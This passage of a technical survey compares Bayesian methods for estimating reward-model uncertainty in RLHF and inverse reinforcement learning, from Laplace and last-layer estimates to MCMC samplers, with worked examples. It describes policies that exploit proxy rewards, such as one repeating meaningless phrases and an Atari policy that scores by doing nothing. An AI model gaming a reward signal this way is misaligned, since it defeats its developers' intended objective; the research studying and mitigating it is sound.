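$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 21 & 20 \\ 20 & 21 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.51 & -0.49 \\ -0.49 & 0.51 \end{pmatrix}$$

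The table shows the variance of four responses, and what happens with ten times as much data.

| Length, sources | Variance, 100 comparisons | Variance, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 3, 3 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3, 0 | 4.61 | 4.51 |

The variance grows with the square of the distance in every direction, but it is about ten times larger for a long answer without sources than for an equally long one with them. More comparisons of the same kind hardly reduce the variance for the unsourced answer.

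With fixed features, the posterior has only one peak, but this method leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the features capture how many citations an answer has but not whether the sources are real, an answer with invented sources has the same $f$ and the same small variance as one with real sources.

### Laplace on LoRA weights

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, let more of the network vary. They fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter proxy with LoRA, then applied the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels and the evaluation. They illustrate over-optimisation with a policy trained too long on a proxy. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, it repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The proxy scored the answer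 7.1 and the gold model −0.9.

The main test was best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. With the unpenalised proxy, the gold reward of the selected responses fell at large $n$. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace standard deviation or variance from the proxy reward gave considerably better results. The two penalties performed about equally well at moderate strengths, but at very large multiples the standard deviation penalty did more harm than the variance penalty.

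An ensemble that averaged several proxies also did much better than a single proxy, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. The main comparisons omit the most relevant one here, between the penalised single model and the ensemble. Yang and colleagues say that the method gave the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but they report no results from those runs.

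Their formula for the combined method is revealing, though. If member $i$ of $n$ has Laplace variance $\Lambda_i$, they base the penalty on

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \Lambda_i$$

This is the variance of an average of independent Gaussians, and it has no term for disagreement between the members. If four members score a suspect response 2 and a fifth scores it −3, each with a variance of 0.09, the formula gives 0.018, whereas treating the five Gaussians as one mixture gives 4.09. The improvement over the plain ensemble therefore came from uncertainty around each member's peak, not from disagreement between members.

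### A last-layer estimate in reinforcement learning

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Their uncertainty is

$$U = b\sqrt{f^\top M^{-1} f}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{training responses}} f f^\top$$

The penalty is derived as a bound, up to a constant, on the error of the learned reward for an infinitely wide network. The multiplier $b$, which was tuned, sets the size of the penalty.

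$M$ adds up the features of each response separately, whereas the Laplace version uses the difference within each pair. Suppose that both answers in all 100 training pairs are formal, with a formality feature of 1. The annotators' choices then provide no information about the weight on formality. With formality as the only feature and $\lambda = 1$, Laplace gives an answer with formality 3 a variance of 9, while $f^\top M^{-1} f$ is 9/201, or about 0.04. So $U$ measures how unfamiliar a response's features are, which can differ from how uncertain its reward remains given the preference data. However, $U$ largely avoids the meaningless variance from the free constant $C(x)$, which is also the same for both answers in a pair.

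Zhang and colleagues tested $U$ by training policies with no KL penalty on proxies trained with 30% of their labels wrong. On both dialogue and TL;DR summaries, $U$ rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. They compared $U$ with the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, chosen to use about as much memory in total. The disagreement tracked the gap less well, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily as the gap widened. An ensemble of five did no better. Another Bayesian method, a Gaussian process on the same last-layer features, also tracked the gap, but on TL;DR its variance rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

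They then trained policies on real human preferences, subtracting either $U$ or the three-model ensemble's disagreement from each response's reward. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers in both orders, and three people settled the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. On TL;DR, the policy that used $U$ won 64 of 100 comparisons and lost 26. On dialogue, it won 79 of 200 and lost 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

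Their full method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), uses the uncertainty differently. Penalising each response separately amounts to assuming a different worst-case reward function for every response. AdvPO instead looks for the one scoring layer, within the confidence region, that is worst for the policy as a whole. Let $\bar g$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy then maximises

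$$\hat\theta \cdot \bar g - b\sqrt{\bar g^\top M^{-1} \bar g}$$

If half of the responses differ from the references by $(1,-1)$ and half by $(-1,1)$, the average difference is zero. The penalty is also zero, because any scoring layer that overrates the first kind underrates the second by the same amount. A separate penalty on each response would lower the reward for both kinds.

In the proxy-and-gold test, AdvPO prevented the fall in gold reward seen with ordinary PPO. On TL;DR summaries it beat PPO 75 to 18, but the lead shrank to 55 to 39 when PPO also used the reference responses. Much of AdvPO's advantage on that task therefore comes from good reference responses.

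### Bayesian reward models since 2026

More recent work learns the distribution during training through *variational inference*, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to bring it close to the posterior. The usual criterion heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has little, so a distribution with a single peak tends to settle on one mode.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the score as a sum of factors:

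$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\, \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k, \Phi_k \ge 0$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly the response shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight that factor has in every score. The priors push most values of both towards zero. Trained on 40,000 comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this reward model predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for the average of three. On RewardBench, a collection of harder comparisons, the accuracies, in the same order, were 72.5%, 64.5% and 65.2%. With the newer Gemma 2, the ranking was the same but the gaps were smaller. In a separate test with 8 billion parameters, training took about 1% longer than for an ordinary reward model, whereas an ensemble of three takes three times as long.

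Best-of-$n$ selection with up to 405 responses, a KL divergence of about 5 nats, over-optimised the ordinary reward model, while the factor model continued to track the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning results are weaker than Duan and colleagues suggest. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over two starting models on eight benchmarks, but averaging the individual scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2. About two thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33 to 72%. These tests did not include the three-member ensemble.

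The method subtracts no uncertainty penalty, so a better prior can explain its success but a wider posterior cannot. On comparisons designed so that the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The prior seems to have weakened an error that ensemble members tend to share, without any search for other modes.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place the uncertainty on something else. Their network reads a few example comparisons and outputs a distribution for the probability that one response beats another:

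$$z \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau\big), \qquad \mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2)$$

The $u$ values are the responses' scores, and $\tau$ is the confidence. This is a belief about one comparison, not a posterior over reward functions. Hong and colleagues prove that the training loss for a comparison has a single best solution with finite $\mu$ and $\tau$. With eight examples and their preferred settings, the solution is $\tau = 82$ and $\mu = 81/82$, which limits the score difference to about 4.4. This limit covers only the training comparisons, not unfamiliar responses, though they present it as a guarantee against over-optimisation. The best $\tau$ is also the same for every comparison with the same number of examples, so the loss does not train the network to assign lower confidence to some responses than to others.

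For reinforcement learning, the method multiplies each score $u$ by a measure of confidence. This lowers the reward for uncertain responses only if $u$ is positive. If $u$ is −2, a confidence of 0.5 raises the reward to −1. The free constant shifts the zero point, so it is partly arbitrary whether the method penalises or rewards uncertainty. A policy trained on these rewards solved 53.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary reward model and 50.4% for a check against the correct answer. The main experiments include neither an ensemble nor a proxy-and-gold test.

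*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several scoring heads on one shared network into a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution by the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. A second small network weights the heads by an estimate of how well each predicts success from the current step. The method then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores, using the same exponential weighting as the adversary described by Hahami and colleagues. "Bayesian" is a loose description, because the weights change from one step of a solution to the next, whereas a posterior gives each reward function one weight that applies everywhere.

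The average calibration error on four visual reasoning benchmarks fell from 0.257 with a standard process reward model to 0.186 with the new one. Choosing the best of 16 solutions gave 56.5% accuracy with the new model, against 55.0% with the standard one. Without its shift towards lower scores, the new model reached 55.7%. Qiao and colleagues introduced the shift to correct a known bias in the estimated chance of success, which is too high because the training labels often come from a stronger model than the one whose solutions are being scored. Every head can share that bias, so lowering the scores helps even if the heads agree. Best-of-16 is mild optimisation, at about 1.8 nats, and the main experiments have no plain ensemble as a baseline.

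### Several peaks caused by disagreement among raters

Some reward models predict a reward distribution with several peaks without representing several modes of the posterior. Hahami and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Dorka that uses quantile regression to learn the whole distribution of rewards for a response and optimises the policy against the lower quantiles of that distribution. A quantile is a value below which a given share of the rewards fall.

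Suppose 70% of raters would score an answer 4 and the rest would score it −1. A quantile model that learns this correctly predicts a distribution with two peaks, and its 10% quantile is −1. More ratings would make the estimated peaks more exact, but both would remain. If the uncertainty were instead between two reward functions, one giving the answer 4 and the other −1, enough ratings of that answer would rule one of them out.

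Optimising a low quantile protects the minority of raters who dislike an answer, but it does not help when the model wrongly gives a high score to an answer that every rater would dislike, because both peaks of the predicted reward distribution may then be too high. Training several quantile models would help to separate disagreement among raters from uncertainty about what they think. The spread within each model would reflect the disagreement, and the differences between models would reflect the uncertainty.

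### Width and missing modes

Of these studies, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest to comparing a single-mode estimate with an ensemble that uses equal computing resources. Their result favours the single mode, but the ensemble members had fewer than half as many parameters as the single-mode reward model and came from a different pretrained model, OpenLLaMA, so their scores may have been less accurate. An ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models would have removed this difference but used about three times the computing resources. Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement within such an ensemble but did not include a policy based on it in their comparison.

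A wide Gaussian around one mode could work even if the posterior has several. Modes that still fit a large dataset differ mainly on unfamiliar responses, where the Gaussian's variance also grows. The Gaussian can therefore penalise many responses that a missed mode would have scored low, although the curvature at one mode contains no information about the scores at another.

The Gaussian has to be wider than the true posterior to do this, because its mean stays where it was. In the earlier example, a second mode with a weight of 0.2 lowered the suspect response's mean from 2 to 1 and raised its variance to 4.09. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, a Gaussian centred on the first mode would need a variance of 6.09 to give the same penalised reward. Tuning the penalty can have the same effect as the extra width if the variance is already much larger for bad responses than for good ones.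 It cannot help with the invented sources, because their features look just like those of a good answer.

If a Gaussian matched an ensemble in a fair test, that would be evidence against spending extra compute on a sampler that crosses between modes, but weaker evidence that the modes don't exist. Langevin sampling, a random walk guided by the gradient of the loss, is a compromise. It can start from one trained reward model and explore the surrounding region without assuming that the posterior there is Gaussian.

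## Sampling reward functions in small problems

We can only judge whether a Gaussian or an ensemble understates uncertainty by comparing it with the true posterior, which nobody has for a language reward model. But in problems with only a few unknown rewards, a Markov chain can run long enough to approximate the posterior almost exactly. Most of these problems come from inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a reward from an expert's actions instead of from comparisons.

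### How the samplers move

Metropolis–Hastings is the general form of the random walk described earlier. From the current reward parameters $\theta$, it draws a candidate $\theta'$ from a proposal distribution $q(\theta' \mid \theta)$, usually a Gaussian centred on $\theta$. It then computes

$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\theta' \mid D)\, q(\theta \mid \theta')}{p(\theta \mid D)\, q(\theta' \mid \theta)}\right)$$

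and moves to $\theta'$ with probability $a$. Otherwise it stays and counts $\theta$ once more. With a Gaussian proposal the two $q$ terms cancel. The posterior's normalising constant always cancels, which is fortunate because it is usually impossible to compute. A candidate that lowers the log posterior by 1.2 has a 30% chance of acceptance. Long steps mostly land somewhere improbable and fail, while short steps succeed but leave each sample almost identical to the last.

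Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to make longer moves. It treats $\theta$ as the position of a ball on a landscape of height $-\log p(\theta \mid D)$, so that probable reward functions lie in valleys. Each step begins with a random push, a momentum $m$ from a standard normal distribution. The ball then rolls, repeating three small updates:

$$m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla \log p(\theta \mid D), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon m, \qquad m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla \log p(\theta \mid D)$$

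With infinitely small updates, the total energy $E = -\log p(\theta \mid D) + \lVert m \rVert^2/2$ would stay constant. Finite updates change it slightly, so the sampler accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}})$. Because the energy changes so little, even a distant end point can have a high chance of acceptance.

HMC still has trouble crossing the hill between two valleys. In one dimension, a ball at the bottom of a valley needs a kinetic energy of at least 20 to cross a point that is $e^{20}$ times less probable than the bottom, and a random push supplies that much about once in four billion tries. Yao and colleagues cite a result that even an optimally tuned HMC sampler moves between two modes as poorly as a random walk. A common precaution is to run many chains from different starting points, as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*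 (2023) does when searching for ways a control system can fail.

### A check that all the chains can pass

The standard convergence check, $\hat R$ ("R-hat"), compares several chains with each other. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain, $V$ the variance of the chains' means, and $n$ the number of samples per chain. Then

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

If the chains have all explored the same distribution, $V$ is tiny and $\hat R$ is close to 1.

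The suspect response from earlier scored about 2 in one mode and −3 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. If three of four chains settle in the first mode and one in the second, $V$ is 6.25, $W$ is 0.09 and $\hat R$ is about 8.4, which clearly shows that the chains disagree. If all four settle in the first mode, $\hat R$ is about 1.00 and the check passes, even though the chains have missed the second mode. If a fifth of the possible starting points lead to the second mode, four chains will all miss it 41% of the time.

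So $\hat R$ can miss other modes, just as an ensemble can when its members share a basin. Yao and colleagues recommend widely scattered starting points, but acknowledge that no number of runs can rule out a missed mode. They also compute $\hat R$ from the two halves of a single chain. Most of their chains pass this check, with values below 1.05, even though their method is designed for chains that fail to mix with one another.

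### Nine unknown rewards

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues used a three-by-three grid, which is small enough for the sampling to be trustworthy. The grid has an unsafe square worth −30 and a final square worth 10. The learner sees 50 steps of the expert's walk and starts from a prior that gives each square's reward a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

The first sampler for such problems, PolicyWalk, dates from 2007. It moves to a neighbouring point on a grid of possible rewards, then has to solve the whole planning problem again to work out how an expert would act under the new rewards. Bajgar and colleagues' method, ValueWalk, goes the other way. It proposes the $Q$-values, meaning the total future reward from each action, and reads off the rewards that they imply:

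$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. If an action has a $Q$-value of 7 and leads to a square whose best $Q$-value is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then its immediate reward must be 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2. This calculation has a simple gradient, so ValueWalk can use HMC. The table shows how many seconds each method took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, called an effective sample.

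| Method | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, HMC made sampling about 13 times faster, and working with $Q$-values made it another 24 times faster.

On the small grid, ValueWalk drew 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps, and $\hat R$ was at most 1.01 for every square. A million samples from PolicyWalk, which moves quite differently, gave matching distributions for all nine rewards. This agreement is better evidence than $\hat R$, which cannot detect a mode that no chain has visited. Both samplers make local moves, so both could have missed a distant mode, but the agreement is fairly convincing in nine dimensions with a smooth prior.

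The comparison method was AVRIL, a variational method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fits a normal distribution to each square's reward. It is the approximation described earlier that made some posteriors about four times too narrow by fixing the $Q$-values at a single estimate. In the formula above, uncertainty about $R$ comes from uncertainty about the two $Q$ terms, so fixing both leaves the reward almost no room to vary beyond the slack that AVRIL allows in the equation.

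*Inference over radiative transfer models using variational and expectation maximization methods* (2022) gives a toy example of a missed mode. The data give the values of $c_1^2$ and $c_1 c_2$. If both are 4, then $(c_1, c_2) = (2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ fit equally well. A variational method found only the first solution, while HMC samples covered both.

A separate problem was that AVRIL's reward estimate for the unsafe square was no lower than for most other squares, because the expert never stepped on it and AVRIL does not take into account how the squares connect. A version that used this information corrected the problem.

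### Two explanations of one walk

The expert's walk to the final square fits either a positive reward there or a mildly negative one when the other squares are negative too. Suppose every other square gives a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Wandering forever is then worth −10, so the expert heads straight for the final square even if its reward is −3. If the other squares give 0, wandering is worth 0, and the expert would head for the final square only if its reward were positive.

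The two explanations predict the same walk on this grid but different behaviour on others. If the grid also had a square worth 0.5 per step, staying there for ever would be worth 5. An expert who values the final square at 10 would still go to it, but one who was only escaping would stay on the new square. A separate normal distribution for each square cannot represent these two alternatives, because it leaves out how the rewards vary together.

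Sampling takes much longer on larger problems. On three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft), ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, and AVRIL between 1 and 5 minutes. ValueWalk took at least 24 times as long, with networks of one or two hidden layers of 8 to 24 units, but it reached expert-level performance from fewer demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using it mainly to check methods that need less computation.

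### Checking a Gaussian against the samples

Two years later the group did this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), fitting a single joint Gaussian to the $Q$-values, including the correlations between them. They tested this method, QVIRL, on 100 random eight-by-eight grids with five short demonstrations each, and used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference. The table gives the share of true rewards that fell inside each method's 90% intervals. The last two columns show how well the resulting policies did under the true reward, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is optimal. The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the method's own reward functions.

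| Method | True rewards inside 90% interval | Policy for the mean reward | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

A single Gaussian was about as well calibrated as near-exact sampling once it covered the uncertainty that AVRIL had left out. This counts against the idea that an approximation must represent several modes to be wide enough, at least on problems like these. The test was favourable because the true rewards came from a Gaussian, the same form as the prior, whereas nobody knows what distribution people's preferences over answers come from.

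Caution helped AVRIL a great deal, but AVRIL still did not perform well. It had no clear benefit for ValueWalk and lowered QVIRL's score by about four points. Any uncertainty penalty also faces the problem that even a nearly perfect posterior leads a cautious learner to reject the best available behaviour. On the worst tenth of ValueWalk's reward functions, the truly optimal policy scored −4, barely above a random policy at −17 and far below ValueWalk's own cautious policy at 62. The optimal policy crosses squares that no demonstration visited, and under the posterior those squares could still be bad.

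QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels and played them about as well as a strong method that does not estimate uncertainty. These games are too large for ValueWalk, so there was no reference posterior to check QVIRL's uncertainty against.

### Mixtures and their relabelled copies

Sampling is harder when the posterior is split into separate regions. Myers and colleagues, who fit mixtures of several reward functions to people's rankings, show this with two items and two reward functions, each with one weight. One ranking puts the first item on top and another puts the second on top. The reward functions fit these rankings well if their weights have opposite signs and badly if the signs match, so the posterior has one region where the first weight is positive and another where it is negative.

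Myers and colleagues compared two ways of using 2,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps. One long chain produced samples unevenly spread between the two regions. A hundred chains of 20 steps each, with only the last state of each kept, covered both regions much more evenly.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about missed modes than it seems. The two reward functions have equal shares, so the second region is a relabelled copy of the first, and missing it would not change the predictions. The symmetry also partly explains the even coverage, since starting points that favour neither region will put about half of the short chains in each. If the regions held 0.8 and 0.2 of the posterior probability, the same procedure could easily get the proportions wrong. The regions are also connected rather than separate peaks, because the likelihood keeps its full height along the line between them on which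 the weights are equal and opposite. The long chain seldom crossed because this passage is narrow.

Swapping two reward functions produces a harmless copy if their shares are swapped too, but not if the shares stay fixed and unequal. Half of Yao and colleagues' chains got stuck in a spurious mode because the model fixed the shares at two thirds and one third, and those chains had the two groups the wrong way round. A practical test is to compare the samples' predictions and ignore the samples' weights.

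Pairwise comparisons may be unable to separate the groups, as in the earlier example of raters with opposite rankings. The same happens with any reward function $r$ if half of the raters follow $r$ and half follow $-r$. If $d$ is the difference between two items' scores under $r$, the chance that a random rater prefers the first item is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

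This holds for every pair and for every $r$, so unlimited comparisons from random raters would reveal nothing about what either half wants. Rankings can reveal this, because all the comparisons implied by one ranking come from the same person. The theorem behind Myers and colleagues' six-item rankings also covers larger mixtures. Rankings of $K$ items are in general enough to separate up to $\lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups, which is 6 groups for eight items and 24 for ten. Language preference datasets mostly contain pairs, but recording which annotator made each comparison should recover some of the same information.

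The assumed number of groups doesn't have to be exactly right. In a simulation with five reward functions, Myers and colleagues got about equally good results when they assumed five or seven, and much worse results only when they assumed one.

### Searching for rewards that fit

A more direct example of a sampler missing part of the posterior comes from Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020). Their method, BO-IRL, does not sample. It builds a statistical map of how well each reward function explains the demonstrations and uses the map to decide which one to try next. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour can have very different parameters, so the map describes each one by how strongly it prefers an expert trajectory $\tau$ to a set $F$ of random ones:

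$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' \in F} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}}$$

A constant added to the reward at every step cancels out of this ratio, as the free constant $C(x)$ does in a pairwise comparison. Reward functions that differ only by such a constant map to the same point, so the search counts them as one.

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared BO-IRL with a random-walk sampler for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using a grid of coins and a model of a Swedish road network. The sampler gave high probability to rewards next to the true one but missed other equally probable regions, several of which BO-IRL found. On the road network, some of these regions were ridges, long bands in which any reward with the right trade-off between travel time and left turns explained the drivers' routes. For a robot arm reaching towards a target, the regions were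 disjoint.

BO-IRL also matched the expert on the coin grid after fewer rounds of planning, an average of 16 against 631 for the sampler, though it succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 80% for the sampler. It finds regions but does not estimate how much posterior probability each one holds. Its reward functions also had only a few parameters.

Finding more regions did not always help. On the robot task, the success rate fell late in the search, when BO-IRL found a reward function that fitted the demonstrations better than the earlier ones. It rewarded the arm for being anywhere within a large distance of the target, so touching the target earned no extra reward. Choosing the best-fitting reward function would therefore have produced a worse policy. Penalising disagreement between the new reward function and an earlier one might have avoided this, although nobody tested that.

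### Asking for the data that would decide

When a posterior contains several explanations, the learner can also ask for more data. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable, and the answer to some question is A with probability 0.95 under the first and 0.05 under the second. Observing the answer removes, on average, 0.49 of the 0.69 nats of uncertainty about which function is right. If A has probability 0.5 under both, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but gives no information about the reward.

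An earlier method for choosing demonstrations did not account for this distinction and chose states where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert acts at random, and the method repeatedly chose the jail square, which provided no useful information. Choosing demonstrations by their expected information, calculated from posterior samples, avoids this problem.

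In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues choose questions that target possible mistakes in the learner's policy instead of the reward itself. On a ten-by-ten grid with two starting squares, a version that gives more weight to squares the policy often visits learned a policy with no remaining loss after 50 questions. Without that weighting, targeting mistakes worked only about as well as targeting the reward.

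Choosing questions this way only works if the posterior is wide enough to begin with. In the 2026 study, questions chosen with QVIRL were nearly as useful as those chosen with ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after about ten questions. This may help explain why the fine-tune ensemble in Gleave and Irving's experiment chose comparisons no better than chance, since an ensemble that lacks one of the explanations cannot pick out the questions that would test it.

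### From games to language reward models

The closest of these studies to a language reward model is *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), which learns from preferences. Brown and colleagues trained a network to summarise Atari screens in 64 features and froze it. They then ran Metropolis–Hastings on the weights of a linear scoring layer, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood for 66 comparisons between 12 recorded games. Because this method needs no planning and computes the features only once, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of training for each sample.

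Brown and colleagues used the samples to expose a policy that exploited the learned reward. The policy does nothing in Beam Rider, a shooting game, and survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps. The table compares it with the best of four ordinary policies and includes two policies for Breakout, a game of breaking bricks with a ball. In the table, "Trained" means a policy optimised for the single most probable reward function.

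| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, ordinary | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing scores well on the mean but very badly on the lower bound. Per step, the mean is about +0.001 and the lower bound about −0.016. The posterior left slight uncertainty about whether an idle step is good or bad, and this accumulated over 100,000 steps.

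Breakout shows the opposite error. The trained policy was by far the best player, but its lower bound was much worse than the one for doing nothing, because the best recorded game had scored only 32 and nothing in the data showed that reaching the upper bricks was good. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each policy to the rankings and sampled again. The lower bound for the trained policy rose to 289.1, and the one for doing nothing fell to −13.5.

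The same procedure would work on a language reward model with a frozen network. With 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, each proposal takes about 200 million multiplications, which a GPU can do in about a millisecond. A random walk needs many more steps in 4,096 dimensions than in 64, but HMC would reduce the number. Researchers could use the samples to check the last-layer Gaussians of the previous section, much as ValueWalk was used to check QVIRL. The samples would not reveal missed modes, because the posterior of a linear reward model with a Gaussian prior has only one mode. The Beam Rider results can also be explained without a second mode.

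The separate regions that BO-IRL found are weak evidence about language models, since they arose in problems where the likelihood depends on planning. AVRIL's failure is more relevant, because a Gaussian on the last layer holds the features fixed, as AVRIL held the $Q$-values fixed, and so could be too narrow for the same reason. A fine-tune ensemble, which shares one pretrained network, may have a milder form of the problem. This is an inference from small grids, but it suggests checking what an approximation holds fixed before checking how many modes it covers.

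Letting the features vary too would remove that restriction and allow several modes, but each proposal would then require rerunning the whole network on every training response. Qiao and colleagues call the exact average over reward functions generally intractable and use a weighted sum over a few scoring heads instead. Whether a sampler can do better depends on how well MCMC works on the weights of large networks.

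## Sampling the weights of neural networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset for every small update, which takes too long for most neural networks. Faster samplers estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples, as ordinary training does. The best known is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. For a reward model with weights $\theta$ and $N$ training comparisons, one step on a batch of $B$ comparisons is

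$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[\nabla \log p(\theta) + \frac{N}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is ordinary training with weight decay, and the weights would settle at a peak. The noise keeps them moving.

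A posterior with one weight shows why they spread out by the right amount. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, each step multiplies the weight by $1 - \epsilon/2s^2$ and adds noise of variance $\epsilon$. The two effects balance when the variance of the samples is

$$v = \frac{s^2}{1 - \epsilon/4s^2}$$

which approaches $s^2$ as the steps get smaller. At $\epsilon = s^2$ it is a third too large. SGLD skips the accept-or-reject test that would correct this, and the random batches add noise of their own, so it is only approximately right at any practical step size.

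Small steps cause a different problem. The narrowest direction of the posterior limits $\epsilon$, but the influence of the chain's starting point takes about $2s^2/\epsilon$ steps to fade in a direction of variance $s^2$. Suppose the narrowest direction has a standard deviation of 0.001, so that $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ is reasonable, and the data leave another direction unconstrained with a standard deviation of 1. The starting point's influence in that direction takes about 20 million steps to fade. After 60,000 steps from a trained network, the variance there is about 0.006 instead of 1. The slow directions are the flat ones, such as the trade-off between length and sources in the earlier example. A short chain can therefore understate uncertainty in the same way as a fine-tune ensemble, even without a second mode. Samplers that give each weight its own step size reduce the problem.

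### Hot chains and cold chains

SGLD and HMC both have trouble crossing regions of very low probability between modes. *Parallel tempering* runs extra chains on flattened versions of the posterior, where they can cross these regions easily. A chain at temperature $T$ samples from $p(\theta \mid D)^{1/T}$, so a point that is $e^{20}$ times less probable than the peak at $T = 1$ is only $e^2$ (about seven) times less probable at $T = 10$.

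From time to time, two chains at temperatures $T_i$ and $T_j$ attempt to swap positions. With $E = -\log p(\theta \mid D)$, the swap goes ahead with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\ \exp\Big[\Big(\tfrac{1}{T_i} - \tfrac{1}{T_j}\Big)(E_i - E_j)\Big]\Big)$$

If the hotter chain is at a more probable point, the swap always happens. If the cold chain is at $E = 100$ and a chain at $T = 10$ is at 103, the swap happens 7% of the time. This rule leaves the long-run distribution of every chain unchanged, so the cold chain still samples the true posterior, but it can reach a new mode through a swap without crossing the gap itself.

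In large networks, the hot chains spend nearly all their time at points that the cold chain would reject. Near a roughly Gaussian peak with $d$ weights, $E$ averages $dT/2$ above its minimum. For about half of the swaps to succeed, neighbouring temperatures must be within a factor of about $1 + \sqrt{2/d}$ of each other. With a million weights, that is a difference of 0.14%, so a ladder from $T = 1$ to $T = 10$ needs about 1,600 chains, each with its own copy of the network. Researchers have adapted the method to neural networks, but with approximate swaps and far fewer chains.

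### Chains started from an ensemble

Much recent work avoids the need for chains to cross between basins. Researchers train an ensemble in the usual way, start a separate chain from each member, and pool the samples with equal weight. These *warm-started* chains begin in regions of high probability, and together they cover as many basins as the ensemble did.

They cannot find out how much weight each mode deserves. Suppose $n_j$ of the $K$ chains start in mode $j$ and none ever leaves. However long they run, the pooled average of any quantity $f$ approaches the left-hand expression below, while the posterior average is on the right:

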